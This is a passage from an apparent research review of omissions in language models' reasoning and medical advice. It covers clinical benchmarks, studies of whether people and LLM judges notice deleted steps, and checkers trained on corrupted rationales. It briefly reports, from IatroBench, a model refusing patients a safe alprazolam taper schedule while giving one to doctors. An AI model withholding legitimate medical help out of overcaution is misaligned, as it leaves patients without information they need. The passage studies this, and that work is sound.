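The strongest counterexample comes from medicine. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, compared 95 models on 87 clinical tasks, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction lowered the average score of 82 of the models. To find out what was going wrong, the researchers examined the rationales of four models on three tasks that use hospital records, one on predicting death and two on diagnosis. The judge was OpenAI's o3. It looked for three types of error:

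- **Hallucination:** a claim that neither the record nor medical knowledge supports.
- **Omission:** a relevant or clinically important fact from the record that the rationale leaves out.
- **Incompleteness:** reasoning that is cut off, vague or insufficient to justify the answer.

The short veltracin rationale would count as both an omission and incomplete, since it leaves out the recorded clearance and doesn't justify the dose.

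| Share of rationales with | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| A hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

For the three general-purpose models, hallucinations were between 4 and 14 times as common as omissions. Only Me-LLaMA, a medical model, had more omissions than hallucinations. The researchers attribute this to its training, which focused on answering medical questions rather than working through patient records. Averaging the four models would make omissions look about as common as hallucinations, which was not true of any of them.

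A clinical expert checked the judge, o3, on a random sample of 200 and confirmed about 97% of its hallucination flags and 98% of its omission flags, so false alarms are rare. But the researchers don't report how many omissions it missed, and a judge that flags only the most obvious omissions could also score 98%.

If the judge caught every hallucination, it would have to have missed about 78% of the omissions in GPT-4o's rationales, 88% in Llama's and 93% in Qwen's for omissions to be as common as hallucinations. Judges do miss more omissions than hallucinations, but a gap this large seems unlikely for a judge that had a definition of omission. The ranking of hallucinations above omissions is therefore probably right for these models, but they all date from 2024 and current models may differ.

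### When the missing step is a request for information

Both of these studies gave the model all the information at the start. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) made models request it. Their benchmark, OncoRounds, has 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The model reads an opening description, then requests further findings one at a time over three rounds. It must commit to a diagnosis and a treatment plan in each round.

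Seventeen of the 32 models showed their full reasoning, for a total of 1,008 rationales. Claude Opus 4.6 judged these and found reasoning errors in 89 (8.8%). In two of the most common errors, the model left out a check, either by stopping its search after finding one plausible explanation or by accepting a diagnosis before verifying it. Hallucinated information was rare.

However, the 8.8% doesn't count the most obvious omissions, which are incomplete workups and missed key findings. The researchers excluded these from the list of reasoning errors because other parts of the benchmark already covered them. The figure therefore can't show how omissions compare with other errors.

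The share of available information that the models requested is the more useful measure. It was about 57% in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the third, when genetic test results became available. Several models requested only one or two items in that round before answering. Across the 32 models, those that requested more information had higher overall accuracy (a correlation of 0.69). Not every available item was necessary, so the 74% left unrequested in the third round is not an omission rate.

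Despite this, 91% of the rationales scored at least 6 out of 10 on a rubric for clinical reasoning, a threshold that earlier work proposed for high quality. The judge also assessed errors against what the model knew at the time, so a model that never asked for the genetic results could write a rationale with no marked error. The short veltracin rationale has the same problem if the model never opened the chart, because nothing in it conflicts with the facts the model had.

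The main finding of MedR-Bench, another clinical benchmark, was that models' reasoning was largely factual but left out key steps, according to *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### Omissions from medical advice

The evidence that omissions outnumber other errors is much stronger for advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from written consultations at Stanford in which primary care doctors asked specialists about their patients. It has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten variants of each case with changes to details that should not affect the advice.

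The researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9 by how far its expected benefits outweigh its harms. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

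The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. In the latest version of the paper, omissions account for more than 80% of the severe errors. This percentage is a share of errors, not of responses.

The researchers also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing. All of this doctor's errors are omissions, and 37% of cases had a severe one. The worst model's rate of 24.6% is about two-thirds of that.

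The grading may account for some of the omissions. An automated grader extracted the actions from each response and matched them to the list. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but Wu and colleagues found it very strict, and it often scored an action as omitted when the response only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which models and generalist physicians may not treat as part of the task. Prompts that encouraged completeness improved the scores of the general-purpose models, so these models could have given at least some of the missing advice.

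The cancer-care study by Zhang and colleagues allows an item-by-item comparison of omissions and errors. It uses records from two Chinese hospitals for 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. The researchers picked 941 decision points, from the first tests to follow-up after treatment, and showed the models only what was known at each point. Specialists designed the checklists, which contain 17,688 patient-specific criteria in total.

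For criteria about decisions, use of evidence and the patient's current status, a language model judge could record an *omission* if the response didn't address the point, or an *error* if it conflicted with the evidence or the criterion. Omissions were more common than errors in 29 of the 30 models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with omissions on 7.1% of criteria and errors on 7.4%. GPT-5.1 had the lowest omission rate, 5.2%, with errors on 3.7%. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small medical model, omitted 42.5%.

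The overall rates hide large differences between phases of care. These are the rates for decisions, pooled over all 30 models:

| Phase | Decisions omitted | Decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial work-up | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects of treatment | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Staging questions ask the model to classify how far the cancer has spread. The models nearly always gave a stage, so they failed by giving wrong ones. For example, they misjudged which structures the tumour had invaded or counted harmless lymph nodes as cancerous. For the initial work-up, the model has to decide which tests to list. Models often proposed scans and a biopsy but left out hepatitis B screening or baseline hearing and dental checks.

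An experiment with the wording of the question supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the specific question with a general request to assess the patient and decide the next step, decision scores fell in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. During the work-up, 88% of responses got worse, but in staging more than half of the scores did not change. A more detailed request that listed what to cover raised the average decision score of 28 models, by a median of 2.2 points, but 28 models also became less faithful to the patient's record. Asking for more content can therefore replace some omissions with unsupported claims.

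Zhang and colleagues scored unsupported claims separately, so the comparison between omissions and errors doesn't include them. For the median model, 51% of follow-up responses and 46% of responses about side effects violated at least one criterion for faithfulness to the record. These are shares of responses, while the omission rates are shares of criteria, so we can't tell from them whether unsupported claims or omissions are more common. The finding for 29 of the 30 models shows only that they skipped checklist items more often than they got them wrong.

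In these studies of advice, the criteria on use of evidence are the closest measure of rationales. In the treatment phase, models left out 25.7% of the evidence that the checklists called for and 19.3% of the decisions. At follow-up, they left out 31.8% of the evidence and 30.4% of the decisions. This suggests that models omit supporting reasons at least as often as actions, although the evidence criteria cover only relevant facts, not the inferences that connect them.

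The judge in the cancer-care study agreed with clinical experts on 80% of ratings, and the experts agreed with each other on 84%. In most phases, the difference between omissions and errors is so large that this much disagreement is unlikely to reverse it. The researchers chose cases to cover a range of clinical situations, so they warn that the rates do not estimate how often errors would occur in routine practice.

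### When judges disagree about what was omitted

Judges sometimes disagree about whether a response has omitted anything. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 medical scenarios in which a model's safety training is likely to conflict with the best clinical answer. Some come in pairs, with a patient asking in one version and a doctor in the other.

In one pair, the patient has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if someone stops taking it suddenly. No doctor is available to renew the prescription, and the patient asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five graded responses, though it warned about the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, all five responses included a schedule, so lack of knowledge does not explain the omission.

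Gringras scored omission harm from 0 to 4, and it was higher in answers to patients than in answers to doctors for all five models that allowed a fair comparison. The average difference was 0.38 points with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 0.22 with Gemini 3 Flash. The paired questions also differed in wording and clinical detail, so the asker's identity alone does not explain the gap.

The two judges scored the same 767 responses but disagreed far more about how common omissions were. Claude, following a detailed review protocol, found some omission harm in 551 of them, or 72%. Gemini gave 477 of those 551 a score of zero, and agreement between the two judges was barely better than chance.

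Two physicians who scored 100 responses with Gemini's rubric agreed with it about as closely as they agreed with each other, or more so, which suggests that Gemini was not a poor judge. Gringras attributes the disagreement to the rubric, which caps a refusal's harm score at 1 if the refusal directs the user to help they can actually get. Whether the alprazolam responses omitted something depends on whether a referral is an acceptable substitute for a schedule. The prevalence correction can't resolve this, because it needs an agreed set of true omissions to measure the judge against.

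GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, and an empty response gets the maximum omission score. Nearly all of the empty responses were caused by a technical setting, the limit on output length, so Gringras excluded the model from the main comparison.

None of these figures measures how often models withhold information in ordinary use. Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered a cautious response in at least four models during pilot testing, plus a few control scenarios in which caution was the right answer.

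### Where omission is the most common error

In medical advice, omissions outnumber errors when a grader compares an open-ended response with a list of required actions. The cancer-care study and NOHARM both found this, though they used different cases, lists and judges. The pattern does not hold when the question demands a specific answer, as in diagnosis and staging.

The result depends partly on how omissions are counted. A longer checklist gives a response more opportunities to omit something but doesn't add any false statements to it. For example, a plan for the veltracin patient that correctly covers four actions has no omissions against a list of those four, but six against a list of ten that includes them. The ratio of omissions to errors therefore reflects the length and strictness of the list as well as the model's behaviour. This matters less for NOHARM's severe errors, because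 all three physicians had to agree that leaving out the action could cause severe harm.

The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of errors in rationales by frequency. Omissions were the most common error in the moral judgements that Park and colleagues profiled, but it is unclear how many rationales they affected. In the hospital-record tasks, hallucinations were more common than omissions in three of the four models. The figures for advice can't be used instead, because a skipped kidney check may be counted there as a wrong dose, or not counted at all if the dose happens to be right.

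To measure how often dosing rationales omit a necessary step, pharmacists would have to check a random sample against the charts and drug labels. The sample would have to include rationales that the automated judge had passed as sound, since anything the judge missed would be in those.

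## Whether people and prompted models notice a deleted step

Researchers have to know which steps are missing to measure how many omissions readers overlook, so Park and colleagues deleted the steps themselves. They ran the experiment with 800 people and then gave the same task to six models.

### How the experiment worked

Park and colleagues chose 400 situations from MORALISE, a benchmark of social situations, each with a picture, a short description and a label marking the conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V wrote two rationales for each situation, one ending in the labelled verdict and one in the opposite verdict. GPT-5.2 screened the rationales for errors, two people checked every one, and the researchers regenerated any that failed.

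The researchers then left some rationales intact and planted one error in each of the others. To create an omission, they had a judge model rate how much the verdict depended on each sentence, removed an important one, and edited the sentences around it just enough to keep the text fluent. To create a contradiction, they rewrote an important sentence to deny its original claim. To create a hallucination, they added a believable detail that neither the picture nor the description supported. The judge model checked each edit, and the researchers redid any that lacked the intended error or contained a second one. Two annotators reviewed 120 of the altered rationales and found the intended error in 95.8% of them.

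The deleted sentences therefore mattered to the verdict, like the kidney check in the veltracin example. Readers never saw omissions too subtle for the judge to confirm, so the ones they did see were probably easier to notice than natural ones.

Participants were US workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw only one situation and one rationale (a between-subjects design), so they could not find a deletion by comparing versions or learn from one error what to look for in the next. They first said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

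One weakness of the design is that each situation appeared with only one type of error or with none, so the rationales with omissions covered different situations from those with contradictions. With 400 situations, such differences should mostly average out.

### What readers caught

| Share of participants who reported an error | Intact | Omission | Contradiction | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
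| All rationales | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Verdict matched the label | 4% | 31% | 55% | 51% |
| Verdict was the opposite of the label | 27% | 48% | 82% | 78% |

Of the people who read a rationale with a deleted step, 39.4% reported an error. That figure probably overstates how many noticed the omission, because participants didn't have to say what the error was and some may have had something else in mind. Among readers of intact rationales, 15.5% reported an error. If people who overlook a planted error report one at that same rate, the share who noticed the omission is (39.4 − 15.5) / (100 − 15.5), or about 28%. The same calculation gives 63% for contradictions and 60% for hallucinations.

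Participants reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was the opposite of the label, even in intact rationales. Some of those reports may be fair, since a rationale for a verdict that most people reject probably contains something they would dispute. With the same correction, the share who noticed a contradiction rose from 53% when the verdict matched the label to 75% when it didn't, while the share who noticed an omission only rose from 28% to 29%. Disagreeing with a conclusion may therefore help people find false statements but not missing steps. Each of these groups had only about 100 people, so this pattern needs confirmation.

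Among participants whose verdict matched the label, 69% of those who read a rationale with an omitted step reported no error. A clinician who finds the recommended dose reasonable is in the same position as these participants.

The wording of the question may have lowered the detection figures for omissions, because someone who noticed a missing premise could reasonably answer that the reasoning contained no factual or logical *error*. Park and colleagues tried other wordings with models but not with people.

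Park and colleagues also varied how confident the rationales sounded, using words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged rationales, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include the intact rationales, because the average over damaged rationales alone would be about 58%. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms on intact rationales. The effect of tone was strongest for omissions.

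Participants who missed an omission often also relied on the model. Park and colleagues counted participants as relying on it if they rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher. In the main results, 27.5% of the people who read an omission both missed it and relied on the model, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. An appendix instead reports 42% for omissions when the verdict matched the label and 35% when it didn't. These figures can't both be right, because the overall rate would have to lie between 35% and 42%. In either set, the rate for omissions is at least about twice the rate for the other errors.

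People who missed an error of any type gave an average trust score of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact rationales, while those who reported an error gave an average of 1.99. Noticing an error may have lowered their trust, but people who already distrusted the verdict may also have been more likely to say the reasoning was wrong.

### The same rationales, judged by models

Park and colleagues gave the damaged rationales to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the models detected 30% to 68% of the omissions, 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the hallucinations. Omissions were the hardest type for all six models to detect.

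The researchers also repeated the task five times on 50 rationales of each type. The judge identified contradictions in every call and hallucinations in 95.6% of calls, but omissions in only 28.4%. It missed 58% of the omissions in all five calls.

Park and colleagues describe omission detection as unstable, but the judge also missed many of the same omissions on every call. If every omission had the same 28.4% chance of being caught in each call, five calls would catch about 81% of them at least once, but they actually caught about half that many. The judge found those omissions in about two-thirds of calls. Repeating the question therefore helps little, and a majority vote over the five calls would still miss more than half of the omissions.

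### How the wording of the question changes the result

Changing the question made a much larger difference. Park and colleagues compared three prompts on rationales whose errors they already knew:

| Prompt | False alarms on intact rationales | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
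| Also defines the three error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also tells the judge to look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When asked the general question, the judge flagged rationales with an omission only 11 percentage points more often than intact ones. With the prompt that included definitions, it caught far more omissions and raised no more false alarms. Park and colleagues also used this prompt to count errors in natural rationales. With the third prompt, the judge improved less at catching omissions, raised many more false alarms, and missed more of the other errors.

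The number of extra false alarms for each additional omission found depends on how many rationales have omissions. If 20 out of 100 do, the prompt with definitions catches about 16 of them and raises 16 false alarms. The prompt aimed at missing premises, which produced that last gain, catches 18 and raises 40. A clinician would have to read 24 more wrongly flagged rationales to find two more omissions.

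It is unclear which prompt produced the 30% to 68% range for the six models. According to the appendix and the limitations section, it was the general question, but the main text suggests it was the version with definitions. If it was the general question, all six models might do much better when given definitions.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on a different task, in which models reviewed proposed lists of correct answers to vocabulary questions and could remove or add entries. A 7-billion-parameter model caught 71% of the wrong entries that the researchers planted, but restored only 10% of the correct entries that they deleted. A 72-billion-parameter model restored 37.5%, but also proposed more than five unsupported additions per list that was already complete.

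### Deleted steps in grade-school arithmetic

Prompted judges did even worse on mathematics. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, took worked solutions to GSM8K problems and either deleted a required step or inserted a plausible invented fact. Four judge models then had to say whether the answer followed. These are the shares of solutions that each judge marked invalid:

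| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest judge flagged invented facts about six times as often as deleted steps, while the three smaller ones showed no difference between the two. Madiraju had expected the judges to be more lenient towards invented facts than towards deleted steps.

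The smaller judges' results are weak evidence about omissions in particular. Qwen2.5-3B answered "valid" to almost everything, and Madiraju did not include solutions with plain arithmetic errors, which would have shown whether these judges could reject anything at all. The largest judge could, since it flagged 44 of the 150 solutions with an invented fact, 7 of the 150 with a deleted step, and 3 of the 150 intact ones. It may have detected invented facts better than the smaller judges for reasons other than size, because it also ran at lower numerical precision and on different software.

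Madiraju points out that a judge can be correct to pass a solution with a deleted step. The judges had to say whether the answer followed, and it does if a reader can work out the missing step from the rest. The high pass rates therefore show that the judges were insensitive to missing steps, but not that they accepted invalid reasoning. The experiment had no condition that tested this by telling the judges to check that every step was present.

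Another of Madiraju's tests suggests that many gaps in these problems are easy to fill. Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest Gemma model tested, received chains of reasoning with one intermediate value deleted. It still reached the correct answer 42% of the time when the missing value came early in the chain, 78% when it came in the middle and 98% when it came late. A model that can fill a gap that easily has little reason to call the answer unsupported.

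### Facts deleted from clinical notes

The closest evidence from medicine comes from clinical notes, which record a consultation rather than argue for a conclusion. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. The damaged note lacked a fact from the consultation, such as a drug allergy, in 293 pairs and contained a false or altered fact in 202. The LLM judge always had the consultation transcript, so it could have looked up anything missing.

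Fox and colleagues first measured how often a judge model scored the damaged note lower than the intact version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. Across eight versions of the prompt and scoring method, a GPT-family judge got between 0.79 and 0.94 on false or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, two of the eight versions got 0.55 and 0.68 on missing facts, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 on false ones.

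In practice, a judge sees one note and has no intact copy to compare it with. The versions that asked for a yes or no on both accuracy and completeness flagged the most omissions. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the intact notes.

Better prompt wording helped much less in Fox and colleagues' tests than in Park and colleagues'. One judge that Fox and colleagues tested was already in commercial use, and its prompt included a statement that omissions are not errors. With that prompt, it flagged 16.4% of the notes with a missing fact. Removing the statement lowered the figure to 13.1%, and adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts.

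Part of the difference is probably due to how hard the deletion was to find. Park and colleagues took short moral rationales and deleted a sentence on which the verdict depended. Fox and colleagues deleted one fact from notes that typically contained dozens, and most of their judges had to answer without extended reasoning. When they let one judge reason at length, its score on missing facts rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on false facts also rose, so the gap between the two scores did not close.

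Changing the task brought a larger improvement. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check whether each one was in the note. This scored 0.79 on missing facts, compared with 0.57 for the plain judge on the same pairs. The plain judge scored only 0.63 when it was given such a list but still asked for one overall score. A version that flagged a note whenever a critical fact was absent caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact ones. A single prompt that told the model to list and check the facts itself, with room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

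On 261 real notes from commercial software, the false alarm rates of the two methods rose to 22% and 44%, probably because real notes leave out many things that a strict list includes.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

Park and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, an omission leaves nothing to point to, unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, so readers have to know what should have been there to notice that it's missing. Second, when the missing step is obvious, readers may fill it in without realizing, or notice the gap and consider it harmless.

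There is good evidence that models find omissions harder to notice when nothing marks them. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models are poor at identifying text removed from a document but do much better when a placeholder marks each gap. According to Fox and colleagues, the models had the original and edited documents side by side. They didn't need to infer anything or judge whether the missing text was important, so filling in the gaps from context can't easily explain their failures. It also can't easily explain a failure to notice that an allergy is missing from a clinical note, since nobody can guess an allergy from the rest of the note.

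Models also seem to know what belongs in a gap when someone shows them where it is. In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed a step from everyday instructions, marked the place and offered four candidates. GPT-5.6-sol picked the right one 74% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 78%, compared with 25% for guessing, though choosing among four options is easier than thinking of the missing step unaided. Some small models did no better than guessing, so they may fail because they lack the knowledge.

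Some evidence also supports the explanation that judges fill in missing steps. In the clinical notes, the best of the eight versions scored 0.69 when every trace of a fact was gone, 0.61 when a fragment remained and 0.53 when the note still stated the fact somewhere else. The judge penalized a missing fact less often when a reader could recover it more easily. Omission detection also rose from 31% to 79% with the definitions in Park and colleagues' second prompt, which added no cue to the rationale itself. The judge must already have been able to find many of those gaps, but either did not check for them or did not count them as errors.

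Madiraju's judges probably passed so many solutions in large part because they filled in the missing steps, which were often easy to reconstruct. When an omitted fact exists only in a chart or transcript, the lack of a cue better explains why it goes unnoticed. The cause is less clear for the 800 participants, since nobody asked those who missed an omission whether they had supplied the premise themselves.

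The lack of a cue may not hinder every human reader in the same way. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors. The physicians were much worse than the crowd workers at catching false statements but about as good at catching omissions. The two tasks are too different to attribute this difference to medical training.

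### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by independently varying whether a reader can infer the deleted step and whether anything marks the gap. The studies with clinical notes and *AbsenceBench* each come close to varying one of these factors.

Suppose the rationale for the veltracin patient with a clearance of 62 ends by recommending 400 mg every 12 hours, or 800 mg a day. One sentence says that every 12 hours means twice a day, and another gives her clearance and says that the label's reduction for poor kidney function does not apply. Any reader can supply the first sentence, but supplying the second requires the chart. The researchers would delete one of these sentences or neither, and give every reader the chart and the label. Half of the readers would also see a note at one point in the text saying that a step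 may be missing there. Some intact rationales would need the same note so that it doesn't reveal whether a step was deleted.

The most informative group would be the readers who get the rationale with the kidney check deleted and no note. If readers overlook only gaps they can fill themselves, most of this group should notice the missing check. If the problem is the lack of a cue, most should miss it, and readers who get the note should find it more often. Both explanations could be true, in which case readers would notice the missing kidney check more often than the missing arithmetic, and the note would help with both.

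Readers should also answer separately whether a step is missing and whether the conclusion needs it, so that those who notice a gap but consider it harmless aren't counted as having missed it. Afterwards, they should list the checks that a veltracin dose requires, to identify anyone who missed the omission because they didn't know the kidney rule. Researchers could also tell models not to fill in gaps. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a grading prompt with instructions to pretend not to know much mathematics and "Do not fill in gaps yourself." If models miss deleted steps because they fill them in, such an instruction should raise detection most for the steps that are easiest to infer.

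Pharmacists and current models would be the right subjects for a test of whether deleted steps are noticed in dosing rationales. The existing experiments with deleted reasoning steps used crowd workers reading about moral situations and small models checking grade-school arithmetic. Even GPT-5.2, one of the strongest judges that Park and colleagues tested, is well behind the best models of late 2026. Those models may notice more deleted steps, but the rates measured so far can't show how many more, or whether they would do so in a dosing rationale.

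## Training a checker on paired sound and corrupted rationales

Prompted judges miss many deleted steps, and rewording their instructions helps only on some tasks. The alternative is to train a checker on contrastive pairs, each made up of a sound rationale and a corrupted copy. A language model falsifies some steps in the copy, and the builder deletes others. The builder then labels every step in both versions, and the checker learns to predict the labels. Two clinical checkers trained this way separate sound from corrupted text almost perfectly, but their published results don't show how well either one detects a deletion.

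### Earlier work on false steps and flawed reasons

In *Deductive Beam Search*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small checker on false steps that a program made from correct arithmetic solutions. The program replaced a number in an equation, moved a later step forward, or inserted a step from an unrelated problem. Training pushed the correct step's score above each false step's score by a set margin.

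Moving a later step earlier in a solution creates something close to an omission. In one problem, Randy spends $10 on lunch and a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream. The sound solution first calculates that he had $20 left after lunch, then adds the $10 back to get $30. The corrupted version starts with 20 + 10 = 30, before deriving the 20. The step that comes too early is labeled "false".

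These errors were less varied than the ones models make, so the researchers added a second round of training. Llama 2 7B wrote ten candidates for the next step, and the one the checker scored lowest became a new false example. Nobody confirmed that it was false, so the checker's mistakes could enter its training data. In a test with one correct step and nine written by Llama 2 7B, the finished checker ranked the correct step first 41% of the time, compared with 32% for ChatGPT, though some of the other nine may also have been right.

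The sound rationale in each pair needs as much care as the corrupted one. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024), Llama 2 7B correctly answered 59% of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged only 19% of the rationales behind those correct answers to be valid.

The researchers then trained checkers on "sound" examples of different quality and tested them on sets of five rationales, only one of which was valid. A checker whose "sound" examples contained almost no valid reasoning did about as well as chance at picking the valid rationale. A checker trained on examples that GPT-4 had approved did significantly better than one trained on ordinary solutions that reached the right answer. Labelling flawed rationales as sound therefore teaches a checker to accept flawed reasoning.

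Kawabata and Sugawara also tried to find better positive examples without GPT-4, by having Llama 2 compare rationales in a knockout tournament. This raised the checker's accuracy at picking the valid rationale from 30% to 39%. But larger tournaments and more votes per match favoured longer rationales, and accuracy fell.

### How the note checker defines steps and errors

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, applied this training method to medicine. The team, from the Mayo Clinic and the University of Illinois, built a checker for notes that a language model writes from a doctor-patient conversation. They used only the "assessment and plan" section, which lists the patient's problems with the reasoning and next actions for each. This part of the note most resembles a rationale.

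A sentence is an obvious unit, but the physicians on the team also wanted labels on parts of the note that matter for other reasons. The checker scores:

- the description of each problem, because insurers and other clinicians rely on the problem list;
- every sentence under a problem;
- the completeness of each problem, and then of the whole note;
- the overall quality of the note, at the very end.

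The researchers added the completeness scores so that the checker would not favour short notes with missing content.

The sound notes came from Gemini Pro 1.0, which wrote them for 1,272 consultations in a format that a panel of internal medicine physicians had recommended. Clinicians who had reviewed model-written notes helped to identify the common errors, and the researchers planted four types:

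- **Factual inaccuracy:** a wrong detail about something the conversation did cover, such as "right" for "left" or a follow-up in six months where the doctor said one.
- **Hallucination:** a symptom, test or treatment that the conversation never mentioned.
- **Unhelpfulness:** a sentence too vague or incomplete to be useful.
- **Incompleteness:** a missing step or a missing problem.

For each of the first three types, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a pool of errors for every consultation. The physicians inspected these errors, and the researchers swapped them into the notes at random. For incompleteness, the researchers deleted steps or whole problems. This produced 9,680 flawed notes, between seven and eight per consultation, with an average of 4.8 errors each, about 1.3 of which were deletions.

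Gemini Pro 1.5 also paraphrased correct sentences, and the researchers put an average of 2.4 paraphrases into each flawed note. They describe this as a way to add variety. It also keeps the checker from learning to recognize Gemini Pro 1.5's style instead of comparing the note with the conversation, which could happen if every sentence that model wrote were an error.

### A worked example with labels

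Suppose the sound veltracin rationale is a note about one problem. A builder could make one flawed version by changing the patient's clearance from 24 to 62, and another by deleting both sentences about her kidneys. Following Wang and colleagues' rules, the labels would be:

| Point that gets a label | Sound | Clearance changed to 62 | Kidney check deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a urinary infection. | + | + | + |
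| The usual dose is 400 mg every 12 hours. | + | + | + |
| The label halves the dose below 30 mL/min. | + | + | Deleted |
| Her clearance is 24 mL/min. | + | − | Deleted |
| She should take 200 mg every 12 hours. | + | + | + |
| Completeness | + | + | − |
| End of note | + | − | − |

The completeness label distinguishes the two flawed versions because it is negative only when something is missing, so a false sentence leaves it positive. The end-of-note label is negative for both versions.

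### What the loss function covers

The checker is a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its training text consists of the conversation followed by the note, with a marker and a label after each step. The model learns by predicting every next token (a word or part of a word), and training minimizes the loss

L = −Σ log p(t_i | t_1, ..., t_i−1), summed over every i in the set I

Here t_i is the i-th token, p is the probability that the model gives it, and I is the set of tokens that count towards the loss. To score a new note, the researchers put a placeholder where each label would go and read off the probability of a plus. The note's score is the product of these probabilities.

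Wang and colleagues compared four choices of I on 80 consultations. The checker succeeded on a consultation if it scored the sound note higher than all of its flawed versions. The table shows its success rate.

| Tokens that count towards the loss | Without paraphrases | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 77.5% | Not reported |
| Labels and step markers | 90.0% | Not reported |
| The whole note, with its labels | 91.2% | 98.8% |
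| The conversation and the note | 95.0% | 97.5% |

Training on the labels alone did worst, even though the checker only has to produce labels. The researchers suggest that the model also has to learn to write notes, perhaps because it had no earlier training on that task. The checker trained only on labels identified the sound note using the end-of-note score 11.2% of the time, which is close to guessing if the test consultations had as many flawed versions as the training ones.

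The researchers chose to compute the loss on the note but not the conversation. This choice also did best at picking the notes that physicians preferred. The same conversation appears in the training data many times, once with each version of its note, so leaving it out of the loss may prevent the model from memorizing it.

Paraphrases raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.6 percentage points in five of six comparisons, and lowered it by 2.5 points in the other. The comparisons used different losses and selections of data. Each consultation counts for 1.25 points, so the smaller changes amount to about two consultations.

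### What 98.8% accuracy means

The best version of the checker picked the sound note in 79 of the 80 consultations, and Gemini Pro 1.5, prompted to act as a judge, picked it in 75. A difference of four notes could be due to chance, and the researchers chose the best version after seeing results on these same 80 consultations. The test notes came from a different model, LLaMA-Clinic, so the checker had to handle unfamiliar writing, but the researchers planted the errors in the same way as in training.

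Choosing the sound note is also much easier than finding every error in the flawed ones. Suppose each consultation has eight flawed notes with five errors each, and the checker catches each error independently and ranks a note below the sound one if it catches at least one error. It could then choose the sound note 98.8% of the time while catching only about 73% of the errors. The true figure may be higher, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

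Step labels were still useful for judging whole notes. The researchers trained another checker on the end-of-note label alone, and it did significantly worse at this than the main checker did with its end-of-note score. Learning where the errors are seems to help a model recognize that a note contains one.

### EviGen's verifier

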